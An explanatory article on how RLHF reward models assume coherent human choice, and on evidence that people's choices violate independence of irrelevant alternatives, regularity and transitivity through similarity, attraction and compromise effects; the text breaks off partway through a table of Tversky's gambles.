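# Bounded rationality and incoherent human choice in the preference data used to train AI

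## What does a reward model assume about human choice?

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI responses a person chose, or of how the person rated them. Developers train chatbots and other AI systems on these records so that the systems give answers people like better. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training algorithm needs a number to increase, but people mostly supply choices, so developers use a statistical model of human choice to turn those choices into numbers. The model began as a 1928 method for rating chess players, and statisticians and psychologists rediscovered it in the 1950s. It assumes that a person attaches a value to each option and usually picks the option with the higher value.

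Psychologists and economists have long known that people do not always choose this way. People's choices can depend on what other options are available, change when they are in a hurry, or form a cycle, in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. How much this matters for AI depends on what the reward model assumes, because only some departures make it fail.

### From comparisons to a trained model

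A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it to imitate good answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why developers also train on comparisons between answers. Written answers are slow and expensive to collect, and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer to imitate. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

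So developers turn to annotators, the people who give choices or ratings. An annotator typically sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. One example in the survey comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to different language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the person preferred that answer.

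Many interfaces collect more than a simple choice between answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook with the same title as the survey, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale without ties that Anthropic used in its early work on Claude. Even there, the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. Lambert also points out that the winning answer need not be correct, since it only has to be preferred to the one shown beside it.

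Comparisons matter most for questions without a checkable answer. A program can test whether the solution to a maths problem is right, but someone has to judge which of two poems is better. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says developers use preferences in such cases. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and outsiders do not know how developers of the latest systems divide the work between the two.

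The reward model gives each response a single score. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs the score. They then fit the model so that differences in score predict people's choices.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Pushing on the score alone can go wrong, because the language model may drift towards responses that score well only through some flaw in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise

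average score − τ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets how heavily it counts.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It can do this because the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best language model gives each response its old probability times exp(score/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. It follows that a response's score equals τ × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so developers can substitute the log ratios for the scores and train the language model on the comparisons directly. The account of human choice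 stays the same, as Liu and colleagues note, so what follows about reward models also applies to DPO.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard account of a choice between two responses is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores. The probability that an annotator chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because only the difference counts.

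The formula gets simpler on another scale. The log odds of a choice are the logarithm of the probability of choosing one option divided by the probability of choosing the other. A 73% chance means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So the Bradley–Terry model amounts to

log odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B).

Developers find the scores by minimising the loss −log P(chosen response over rejected response), averaged over all comparisons. Lambert derives this loss step by step in *Lecture 2* of the same course, starting from the aim of making the observed choices as probable as possible. If the chosen response is 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it is 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's.

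Suppose that 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 of them choose A. The average loss is lowest where the formula gives 73%, at a score difference of about 1. If the annotators split evenly, the best-fitting difference is 0. (In practice a pair often gets only one or two labels, so the reward model has to pool evidence from similar prompts and responses.) Fitting the model thus turns the rate of agreement among annotators into an estimate of how much better one response is. A near-even split counts as evidence that the two responses are about equally good, whatever the reason for the split.

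In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently in 1952, and collect more than twenty ways of arriving at it. They also compare it with the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the curve of the normal distribution instead of the logistic one. The fitted results are usually very similar, so the exact shape of the curve probably matters little. Both models make a much stronger assumption about people, which is that each option can be given one number and nothing else about the pair affects the choice. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems fair, though it leaves open how good the approximation is.

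### Larger menus and irrelevant alternatives

Annotators sometimes see more than two responses. The set of options in front of a person in one choice is the menu, and the logit model extends Bradley–Terry to menus of any size. Each option's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score:

P(A from the menu) = exp(r(A)) / (sum of exp(r) over everything on the menu).

With scores of 1, 0 and 0, the three options have probabilities of 58%, 21% and 21% of being chosen. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the chosen option's probability. If annotators rank the whole menu, developers can treat the ranking as a series of choices, first the best option from the full menu, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model.

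In the example, the first option is still about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the second, just as it would be if only those two were on offer. In general, the ratio of A's probability to B's is exp(r(A) − r(B)) in every menu that contains both, because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proved the less obvious converse, that if every option has a positive probability and IIA holds, choices must follow the logit model. To see why, suppose one option serves as a yardstick, and define the strength of each other option as its odds against the yardstick in a menu of two. By IIA, those odds stay the same in every larger menu that contains both. The odds between A and B must then equal A's strength divided by B's on any menu that includes the yardstick and,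 by IIA again, on any menu that doesn't. Since the probabilities on a menu add up to one, each option's probability is its strength divided by the total strength of the menu. Taking the logarithm of strength as the score gives the logit formula.

Luce put his axiom in a slightly different form, in which the chance of choosing A from a large menu equals the chance that the choice falls within some smaller group containing A, times the chance of choosing A from that group alone. He called it a "canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two forms are equivalent, and that when some probabilities are zero, the chooser behaves as if narrowing the menu to the options that come top in a consistent ranking, with the logit formula applying only among those. This gives some support to the view that IIA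 is what coherence means for a chooser whose choices vary.

But sensible people can violate IIA. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that guesses a person's favourite pet with one of three messages, "dog", "cat" or "feline". Half the people like dogs and half like cats, so they split evenly between "dog" and "cat". A logit model that fits this split, and gives "feline" the same score as "cat", has to predict that each message gets a third of the choices when all three are available. But adding another word for cat would not change dog lovers' choices. "Dog" would still get half, and cat lovers would split the other half evenly between "cat" and "feline". The odds of "dog" against "cat" would therefore change from even to 2 to 1 when "feline" is added, which violates IIA.

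Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences over text do not satisfy IIA, because for any message there are others that are virtually equivalent. They argue from an example rather than a measurement, but it is hard to see how the conclusion could be wrong. The practical harm is much greater when annotators choose among more than two responses.

### Random utility and regularity

Each person in the pet example picks their favourite, and the choices look random only because the next person to choose might be of either type. Economists describe such cases with a random utility model, in which each choice maximises a utility function drawn from a fixed distribution over people or moments.

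The logit model belongs to this family. It adds to each response's score an independent random amount drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), and the person chooses the response with the highest total. The resulting choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit formula. For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model, because the difference between two independent Gumbel amounts follows the logistic curve. The independence assumption fails for "cat" and "feline", because a person who likes one more than average will also like the other more than average.

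The randomness can represent one person's wavering from moment to moment, lasting differences between people, or, often, both. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that each annotator's choices are noisy and that the reward model learns from the choice probabilities averaged over all annotators.

Random utility models need not satisfy IIA, but they all satisfy a weaker condition, regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. If we ignore exact ties, any draw of utilities that makes "dog" the winner from the menu of "dog", "cat" and "feline" gives "dog" a higher utility than "cat", so "dog" also wins from the menu of "dog" and "cat". "Dog" also wins from the smaller menu in any draws where "feline" ranks first and "dog" second. Since the distribution of utilities is the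 same for both menus, "dog" is at least as likely to be chosen from the smaller menu as from the larger one.

The pet lovers obey regularity, because adding "feline" leaves "dog" at a half and lowers "cat" from a half to a quarter. A violation of regularity would be much stronger evidence against the standard picture than a violation of IIA, because no mixture of tastes can produce it. It requires the utilities themselves to change with the menu. Researchers call this general sort of change, in which the other options on the menu alter the relative appeal of two options, a context effect.

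### What pairs alone can test

IIA and regularity both concern what happens when the menu changes. Most preference data consist of pairs, and in such data A and B appear together only on the menu that contains just those two options. Without a second menu for comparison, no amount of pairwise data can confirm or refute IIA across menus.

In the pet example, the failure appears only when people choose among all three messages. When the same people choose between two at a time, they split evenly between "dog" and "cat" and between "dog" and "feline". They also split evenly between "cat" and "feline" if those who see no difference toss a coin. Giving all three messages the same score fits these pairwise results perfectly.

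Pairwise comparisons can test whether choices are consistent with one another. The best-known condition is transitivity, the assumption that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Any ranking by score is transitive because the order of numbers is. Bradley–Terry also requires that the log odds of choosing A over C equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, each choice has log odds of about 1, so the log odds of A over C must be about 2, which means 88% must choose A over C. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this condition in 1955. Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent version, in which the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must be exactly as likely as the cycle in the opposite direction. They also show how to derive the Bradley–Terry formula from the condition.

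For larger sets of responses, the test is the cycle sum, which is the total of the log odds around a closed loop of comparisons. If scores exist, the sum is zero, because the terms in (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) cancel. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states that when a chain of comparisons links all the responses and no choice is certain, some set of scores reproduces the log odds exactly if and only if every loop sums to zero. The scores are then unique, apart from a constant that can be added to all of them. When every loop sums to zero, one can build the scores by giving one response a score of 0 and working outwards, setting each new score to match the log odds of the comparison that leads to it. Two routes to the same response must give it the same score, because otherwise they would form a loop with a nonzero sum.

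Suppose now that 73% choose A over B, 73% choose B over C, but only 60% choose A over C. The log odds of A over C are then 0.4, and the sum around the loop is 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6 rather than 0, so no three scores produce these percentages. Yet the majorities are transitive, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Checking for cycles in the majorities is therefore too weak a test of whether a score exists.

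The cycle test requires comparisons that form a loop among at least three responses to the same prompt, so it cannot be used on a dataset with only two responses per prompt. It also requires enough labels on each pair to estimate the log odds. Because the estimates never sum to exactly zero, the researcher has to show that the sum is larger than chance would produce. When an annotator ranks several responses in a single list and developers split the list into pairs, that annotator's pairs cannot contain a cycle.

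### Limited choosers

In 1955 Herbert Simon argued that theories of choice should replace the all-knowing chooser of economics textbooks with one who has limited knowledge and limited ability to compute. Bounded rationality means making decisions with limited time, information, attention and computing power. An annotator who has a few minutes to read two long answers is an obvious case.

The simplest way to bring such limits into the choice model is to multiply the difference in value by a factor, the sensitivity β:

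log odds of A over B = β × (value of A − value of B).

When two responses differ in value by 1, annotators choose the better one 50% of the time (chance) if β is 0, 62% if it is 0.5, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls β the "rationality parameter" and describes people who choose by this rule as Boltzmann-rational, after a formula in physics. Xing calls it the "attention multiplier". Papers on DPO also use β for the strength of the penalty on drift (τ above), which is unrelated to the annotator.

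If β is the same for every comparison, it does little harm. The fitted score is then β times the true value, so the ranking of responses is still correct. A smaller β shrinks the scores, which makes the penalty on drift weigh more against them, but developers tune that penalty anyway. The harm comes when β varies. Liu and colleagues review models in which β depends on the annotator or the kind of prompt. Xing lets β differ from one comparison to the next, reasoning that some differences between responses are obvious and others take work to find.

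### Noise, bias and choices that no score fits

Critics of preference data make at least three claims that are easy to confuse: that the choices are noisy, that they are systematically biased, and that no single score can represent them. To distinguish these claims, suppose three responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0.

If β is 1 throughout, 73% of annotators choose A over B, 73% choose B over C, and 88% choose A over C. More than a quarter of the labels on the closer pairs are therefore wrong. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for these errors, and with enough labels the fitted scores still converge to 2, 1 and 0, up to an added constant. The noise increases the number of labels needed to get there.

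Suppose next that C is long and that annotators favour long responses, which adds 1.5 to the log odds in favour of C in every comparison. B now wins against C only 38% of the time, and A wins against C 62% of the time. The loop of log odds still sums to zero, and scores of 2, 1 and 1.5 fit the choices perfectly. The reward model wrongly ranks C above B, and the comparisons contain no sign of the mistake. Xing proves more generally that a default in favour of certain formats or of concise answers becomes part of the score if it attaches to each response in this way. More labels only make the wrong scores more precise. To find the bias, a researcher needs an outside standard of which response is better, or an experiment that changes only the length.

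In the final case there is no bias, but sensitivity varies between pairs. The differences between A and B and between B and C are obvious, so β is 1 for both pairs. The difference between A and C is larger but hard to spot, perhaps because they look alike on the surface and C contains an error that takes ten minutes to check, so β is only 0.2. The log odds are 1, 1 and 0.4, which gives the 73%, 73% and 60% from before. The majority favours the better response in every pair, and no annotator leans towards anything irrelevant. Yet no set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the reward model will learn a compromise among them. The faults can also occur together, since a bias specific to a pair rather than a response will usually make the cycle sum nonzero too.

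Lambert traces the use of a single score to the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, under which a person whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if maximising one utility. He argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF: preferences drift, depend on context and framing, can be intransitive, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one number. He may well be right about each of these, but they are not equally serious problems for a single score. Drift may be no worse than noise if it averages out. A framing that always favours the same response is a bias, which a score will fit with no sign of a problem. A score can also represent preferences with many dimensions if the person weighs them the same way every time. But no score can reproduce intransitive choices that persist after the noise has averaged out.

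## Do people's choices depend on what else is on offer?

IIA rules out dependence on context, one of the objections on Lambert's list. Researchers have mostly looked for this dependence in choices between consumer products. They can describe each product with two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating, then add a third product and see whether the ratio of choices between the first two changes. Most of this work concerns the similarity, attraction and compromise effects. All three violate IIA, but the attraction effect can also violate regularity, in which case no mixture of tastes can explain it.

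### The similarity effect

Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer, one at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 out of 100 and one at $2.60 with a rating of 70, and each gets half the sales. The shop then adds a third at $1.75 with a rating of 49. Customers who want a good beer ignore it, and the others split evenly between the two cheap ones. The odds of choosing the $2.60 beer over the $1.80 beer rise from 1:1 to 2:1, as they did for "dog" over "cat" when "feline" was added to the options.

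The similarity effect occurs when a new option takes more than its share of choices from the options it resembles. In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a model to explain it called elimination by aspects. In the model, a person picks a desirable feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Two similar options share most of their features, so they tend to survive or drop out together and split the choices between them.

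By the early 1980s the evidence against IIA was fairly good. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) cites experiments that found the similarity effect in the choices of individuals and of groups. It also describes a 1963 study by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak of choices among gambles, in which IIA failed but regularity held. The beer buyers and pet lovers also obey regularity, and a random utility model can describe them because each person picks a favourite. Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not disproved.

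### The attraction effect

Huber and colleagues set out to disprove it. Their method was to add an option that almost nobody would want. Here is one of their menus:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper than the competitor, but the competitor tastes better, so a sensible person could choose either. The decoy costs the same as the target and tastes worse. The target therefore dominates the decoy, meaning it is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. The competitor does not dominate the decoy, because the decoy is cheaper. Nobody has a good reason to buy the decoy when the target is available, and on most theories of choice, adding it should not affect how people choose between the other two.

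The experiment had 153 business students choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. They all first chose from menus that included a decoy, which the researchers positioned differently for different groups. Some of the students chose again two weeks later with the decoys removed. On average, the decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The target's share rose with the decoy in 18 of 24 comparisons, and each of those 18 increases violated regularity. Only 2% of choices went to the decoys.

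Any one of these comparisons is weak evidence, because most of the groups that saw a particular decoy had fewer than 40 students. And if nobody chooses the decoy, any change in the other two options' shares breaks regularity, because one of them must have gone up. The result is interesting because the shares mostly moved in the direction the researchers had predicted.

The size of the effect also depended on which decoy was added. Decoys like the one in the table, which match the target on its strong attribute and do worse on its weak one, raised the target's share by 13 points. Lowering the decoy's quality further, from 40 to 30, made no clear difference. A decoy with the target's quality but a price of $2.20, between the prices of the two main beers, added only 4 points.

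The effect was much smaller when the researchers compared the two sets of choices made by the same 93 students. The target's share was 53% without the decoys and 56% with them. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier choices, which is plausible, but the larger effect still comes from comparing different groups, not from individual students changing their choices.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found the attraction effect again with 372 marketing students. A $1.90 beer with a rating of 65 got 31% of choices against a $2.80 beer with a rating of 75. The cheaper beer's share rose to 43% when the menu included a decoy that it dominated, and fell to 19% with a decoy that the $2.80 beer dominated. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger among students who were told that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons. Annotators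 who have to defend their labels to a reviewer are in a somewhat similar position, though these students were choosing between beers and cars listed in a table.

Violating regularity is not always foolish. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu. If the restaurant adds a more expensive dish, the diner may now order the one that used to be the most expensive. The diner's rule is consistent, but it depends on how a dish's price compares with the others on the menu, which a fixed score for each dish cannot express.

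Dominance also causes problems in pairwise comparisons, which make up most preference data. Suppose people split evenly between the target and the competitor, and 98% choose the target over the decoy. The Bradley–Terry model gives the target and the competitor the same score, so it predicts that 98% will also choose the competitor over the decoy. But the decoy is 80 cents cheaper than the competitor, and some people who want a cheap beer will take it. If 35% do, the log odds around the loop of three pairs sum to about 3.3, while the model requires 0. Huber and colleagues make the same argument for the extreme case in which nobody picks the decoy over the target. The target's score would then have to be infinitely far above the decoy's, which is impossible if both are a finite distance from the competitor's. These choices don't violate regularity, and an ordinary mixture of tastes can explain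 them, but a single score for each option cannot.

### The compromise effect

Simonson's main aim was to test a new prediction, that an option gains when it becomes the middle one on the menu. One test used television sets:

| Television | Picture quality | Share when the third option is the $503 set | Share when the third option is the $146 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $503 | 100 | 26% | not offered |
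| $350 | 85 | 51% | 43% |
| $299 | 80 | 23% | 48% |
| $146 | 65 | not offered | 9% |

No set dominates another, because each step up in price buys a better picture. On the first menu, the $350 set is the middle option, and more than twice as many people chose it as chose the $299 set. On the second menu, the $299 set is the middle option, and slightly more people chose it than the $350 set. IIA requires the ratio of people choosing one to people choosing the other to be the same on both menus, so it clearly fails. The similarity effect would have shifted choices in the opposite direction, since a new $503 set should take most of its buyers from the $350 set, which is closest to it.

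The figures are only just consistent with regularity. When only the two middle sets are on offer, regularity requires at least 51% of people to choose the $350 set and at least 48% to choose the $299 set. These minimums add up to 99%, which leaves one point to spare. But a random utility model can fit the figures only if almost everyone who bought the $503 set would otherwise have preferred the $299 set to the $350 one. It is hard to believe that the people willing to pay most for a good picture would choose the worse of the two remaining sets.

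A test with calculator batteries avoids this problem. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. The page also described a third battery that they could not buy. When the third battery lasted 10 hours and never corroded, the 12-hour battery was in the middle and got 66% of choices. When the third battery lasted 16 hours and had a 6% chance of corrosion, the 12-hour battery got 40%. Both groups could buy the same two batteries, so the third would have made no difference if each person had picked a favourite from what was available.

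Across five product categories, an option's share rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points when it was in the middle, and the gain was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. The gains varied a lot, and one mouthwash went only from 36% to 38%. Some comparisons changed two of the three options at once, so a share could have risen partly because the new rivals were weaker. The battery and television comparisons are better evidence because they avoid this problem.

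### The replication dispute

The attraction effect became one of the best-known findings in consumer research. Researchers have also reported it in monkeys, frogs, honeybees and slime moulds. But in 2014, the *Journal of Marketing Research* published two papers that cast doubt on whether it is common outside experiments like the original ones.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, noticed that nearly all the earlier studies had described every attribute with a number. They ran 38 studies, many with things people could see or taste, such as fruit, hotel rooms and drinks. In several, they changed only how they presented the options. The table gives the target's share before and after they added a decoy.

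| Choice | Both attributes as numbers | One attribute as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles for about $200 or $500 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Television sets | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The picture of each gamble was a wheel with the chance of winning shaded in, and the picture of each television was a photograph that the researchers had made sharper or blurrier. The decoy roughly doubled the target's share when the gambles were described in numbers, but barely changed it when they were shown as wheels. Across all their studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five that used only numbers, two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and none of the other 27.

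Frederick and colleagues also tried to repeat some famous results, the best known of which concerns a magazine subscription. People could buy web access for $59 or print and web together for $125, and the decoy was print alone, also for $125. In the original study, with 59 MBA students, adding the decoy raised the share choosing the combined subscription from 43% to 72%. When Frederick and colleagues made the same offer to 256 people at a picnic, the share was 26% without the decoy and 23% with it.

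Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect across 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable effects. That is more than the four or five that chance would produce at the 5% threshold, but fewer than they should have found given the statistical power of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect much smaller. However, some of their decoys may not have been decoys for everyone. One menu offered Coca-Cola, Sprite and a lesser-known cola, and whether Coca-Cola dominates the other cola is partly a matter of taste.

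Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that the effect depends on conditions that many of the failed studies did not meet. People have to be close to indifferent between the target and the competitor, and they have to notice easily that the target beats the decoy. Someone who clearly prefers either the target or the competitor will choose it whatever else is on offer. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote this part of the reply to criticize the literature for having studied only people near indifference.

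The reply probably explains some of the failures. In one of Frederick and colleagues' studies, people chose between cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and about half took each. Both groups may have had strong preferences rather than being indifferent, in which case adding a watered-down grape drink would give hardly anyone a reason to switch.

It explains the gamble results less well. The amounts and probabilities were the same in both versions, and hardly anyone chose the decoy in either, so people seem to have noticed that it was worse even when they saw a wheel. Yet the effect disappeared with the wheel. Perhaps people are more likely to compare options one attribute at a time when they see numbers, but the effect can't require numbers if the results with frogs and slime moulds are right.

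### A larger test of how options are displayed

The best evidence since then comes from Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. In a registered report, the journal accepts the plan before the researchers collect the data, so they cannot pick their analysis to suit the result. The experiment had 2,293 American participants and six products. Most participants saw menus of three options. The researchers used 24 display formats for these menus, varying whether the attributes appeared as numbers or bar graphs, whether the options ran across the page or down it, and the order of the target, competitor and decoy.

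The attraction effect appeared in 23 of the 24 cases, and the remaining one showed a trend in the same direction. On average, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers, and weaker when the competitor was placed between the target and the decoy, perhaps because people tend to compare neighbouring options. It was about the same overall whether the options were arranged horizontally or vertically, although an earlier study had found the effect in only one of these layouts.

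Hasan and colleagues compared menus with different decoys, rather than menus with and without a decoy. They offered two versions of each product and randomly chose which version's decoy people saw. Castillo notes that researchers use "attraction effect" for two different effects, only one of which violates regularity. Swapping one decoy for another shows directly that IIA fails, but it does not make the comparison that defines regularity, between an option's share on a menu of three and its share on a menu of two.

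Figures this large still imply a violation of regularity, though. Call the two versions A and B, and suppose that whichever is the target gets 60% of the choices that do not go to the decoy. If 10% of people choose the decoy, A gets 54% of all choices when it is the target, and so does B when it is the target. Regularity requires each to get at least that share when only A and B are offered, which is impossible because the two shares would add up to more than 100%. The contradiction disappears only if the decoy gets at least a sixth of the choices. Hasan and colleagues note that it usually got 5% to 10% in earlier studies.

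The attraction effect is real and does not depend on seeing digits, but how widely it applies is less clear. Hasan and colleagues took three of their products from an earlier study, two of them unchanged, because these had already produced strong effects. For the three products they designed themselves (apartments, cars and laptops), the effect was weaker and was significant in only 11 of the 24 displays, though each test also had fewer choices. A bar graph also still displays quantities, so people can see at a glance that one apartment scores higher than another, which a photograph of the view from the window may not show.

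*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) distinguishes visual attributes that people see as amounts from those they see as differences in kind. The distinction would explain why bar graphs and photographs give such different results, but not the results for wheels, since the shaded part of a wheel is also an amount.

### When the decoy hurts the option it resembles

Adding a decoy sometimes reduces the target's share, which researchers call the repulsion effect. When Frederick and colleagues added the watered-down grape Kool-Aid, the share choosing the ordinary grape drink fell from 53% to 39%. They found a similar drop with the television photographs in the table. Neither drop was quite statistically significant, and the television result did not recur when the researchers repeated the study with about 4,000 people online.

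Simple visual tasks provide firmer evidence. In 2013, Trueblood and colleagues had 49 students pick the largest of three rectangles, hundreds of times each. A slightly narrower copy of one rectangle made people choose the original about two percentage points more often, an attraction effect. Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling (2018) found the opposite, a repulsion effect, with rectangles that were not in a row. Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a similar rectangle experiment, in which a small overall attraction effect was the average of large effects that partly cancelled. Attraction was strong in three orders of the rectangles, repulsion was strong in two, and the last showed little of either.

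One explanation for repulsion is that a bad option makes similar options less appealing, as a sip of weak grape drink might put someone off grape altogether. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* predicts from this idea that repulsion should get stronger as the decoy gets closer to the target. But closeness is also supposed to strengthen attraction, by making the target's superiority easier to see. Until someone can predict which effect will be stronger, it would be risky to correct preference data for context effects by assuming that decoys always help the target.

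Repulsion is as much a problem for the standard models as attraction. If nobody picks the decoy and the target loses share, the competitor must gain that share, which also violates regularity.

### Wine on real shelves

Nearly all of these studies asked people to choose from menus of two or three options, often without giving them what they chose. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, instead studied 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They took prices from the till records and measured quality by each wine's average rating on a popular app. They inferred which wines were available to each customer from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day, which gave menus of 5 to 20 wines.

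They then picked out 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had a better rating, and asked whether the choice between them depended on the other wines on offer. When one of the two was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the others, customers' preference shifted towards it, but only by roughly 1%. The size of the shift depended on the customer's wine-buying history.

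That is a small effect next to the 9 points in the first experiment, but the method may well understate it. Hardly anyone buys a good decoy, so decoys go missing when a researcher reconstructs the shelf from sales. Customers may also not know how other people rate a wine, in which case they cannot tell that one bottle dominates another. However, shops stock what their customers like rather than a random selection, so part of the 1% could reflect differences between neighbourhoods. The study tests IIA but not regularity, because it measures only the relative preference between the two wines.

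### When the options are pieces of writing

Annotators have to form an impression of an AI response's accuracy and clarity by reading it, without being given scores, so the most relevant experiments are those that describe the options in words rather than numbers.

Frederick and colleagues tested the decoy effect with frozen orange juice. The competitor cost $2.00 and had a quality rating of 70, the target cost $1.20 and had a rating of 50, and the decoy cost $1.10 and had a rating of 30. With only these numbers, adding the decoy raised the target's share from 26% to 56%. When the researchers added verbal descriptions to the ratings, the decoy raised the share from 14% to 26%. When they used descriptions without ratings, the share fell from 26% to 22%, even though the decoy's description mentioned a slight flavour of fermented oranges, which made it clearly inferior. The effect did not return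 when the researchers asked people to turn the descriptions into their own ratings before choosing.

The comparison is not perfect. The target did not strictly dominate the decoy, which was ten cents cheaper. The target was also the middle option, so some of the effect with numbers may have been a compromise effect. People also read the same words differently, and only one in ten rated every description within ten points of its original number. But this last problem would arise with AI responses too, because two annotators can disagree about how good the same paragraph is.

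An experiment by Sen in 1998 seemed to show that written descriptions could produce the effect. People read short descriptions of two restaurants, one with good food and a bad atmosphere and the other with the reverse. Adding a decoy, a worse version of the first restaurant, raised the first restaurant's share from 38% to 61%. But Sen left out the 18 people who chose the decoy. With them included, about 37% of those who saw the larger menu chose the first restaurant, almost the same as before. So even the original data show no violation of regularity, only a change in the balance between the two main restaurants. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 200 people, the first restaurant's share went from 47% to 49%, a difference well within chance.

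All this suggests that the attraction effect is probably weak when people compare pieces of writing. It may not appear even when one response is plainly a damaged copy of another, such as the same answer cut off halfway. Frederick and colleagues found no attraction effect when they added a mouldy apple or a bruised orange to a choice between a good apple and a good orange. The compromise effect may be more likely to appear, at least for length, because people can see without reading that one answer is three lines long, another three paragraphs and another three pages. This is a guess, since none of these experiments varied the length of a text.

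The similarity effect requires only that some options appeal to the same people. It can occur without numbers, visible dominance or indifference. Strong tastes make it larger, because a person who definitely wants a short answer will divide their choices among the short answers and ignore the rest. This makes it the most likely of the three effects to appear when annotators choose from several responses.

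The human evidence may not be much of a guide to how AI judges choose. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, to choose between job candidates whose qualifications were described in ordinary sentences, mostly as years of experience. Adding a decoy, a weaker version of one candidate, made both models more likely to choose the stronger version. The effect remained even when the instructions warned about decoys.

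## Are people's preferences transitive and stable?

An annotator who sees only two responses has no third option to sway them. Reward modeling still relies on the assumption that the annotator's choices are transitive and fairly stable. If people answer differently when someone repeats a question or asks it another way, there may be no fixed preference for the reward model's score to represent.

### Small differences that add up

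In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) described how a sensible person might choose in a cycle. In his example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants score 120, 123 and 126, and the lower scorers have more experience. The employer picks 120 over 123 and 123 over 126 because of experience, but 126 over 120 because of intelligence. An annotator could also choose in a cycle by picking the more accurate response, or the clearer one when both seem about equally accurate.

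Tversky tried to produce such cycles with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
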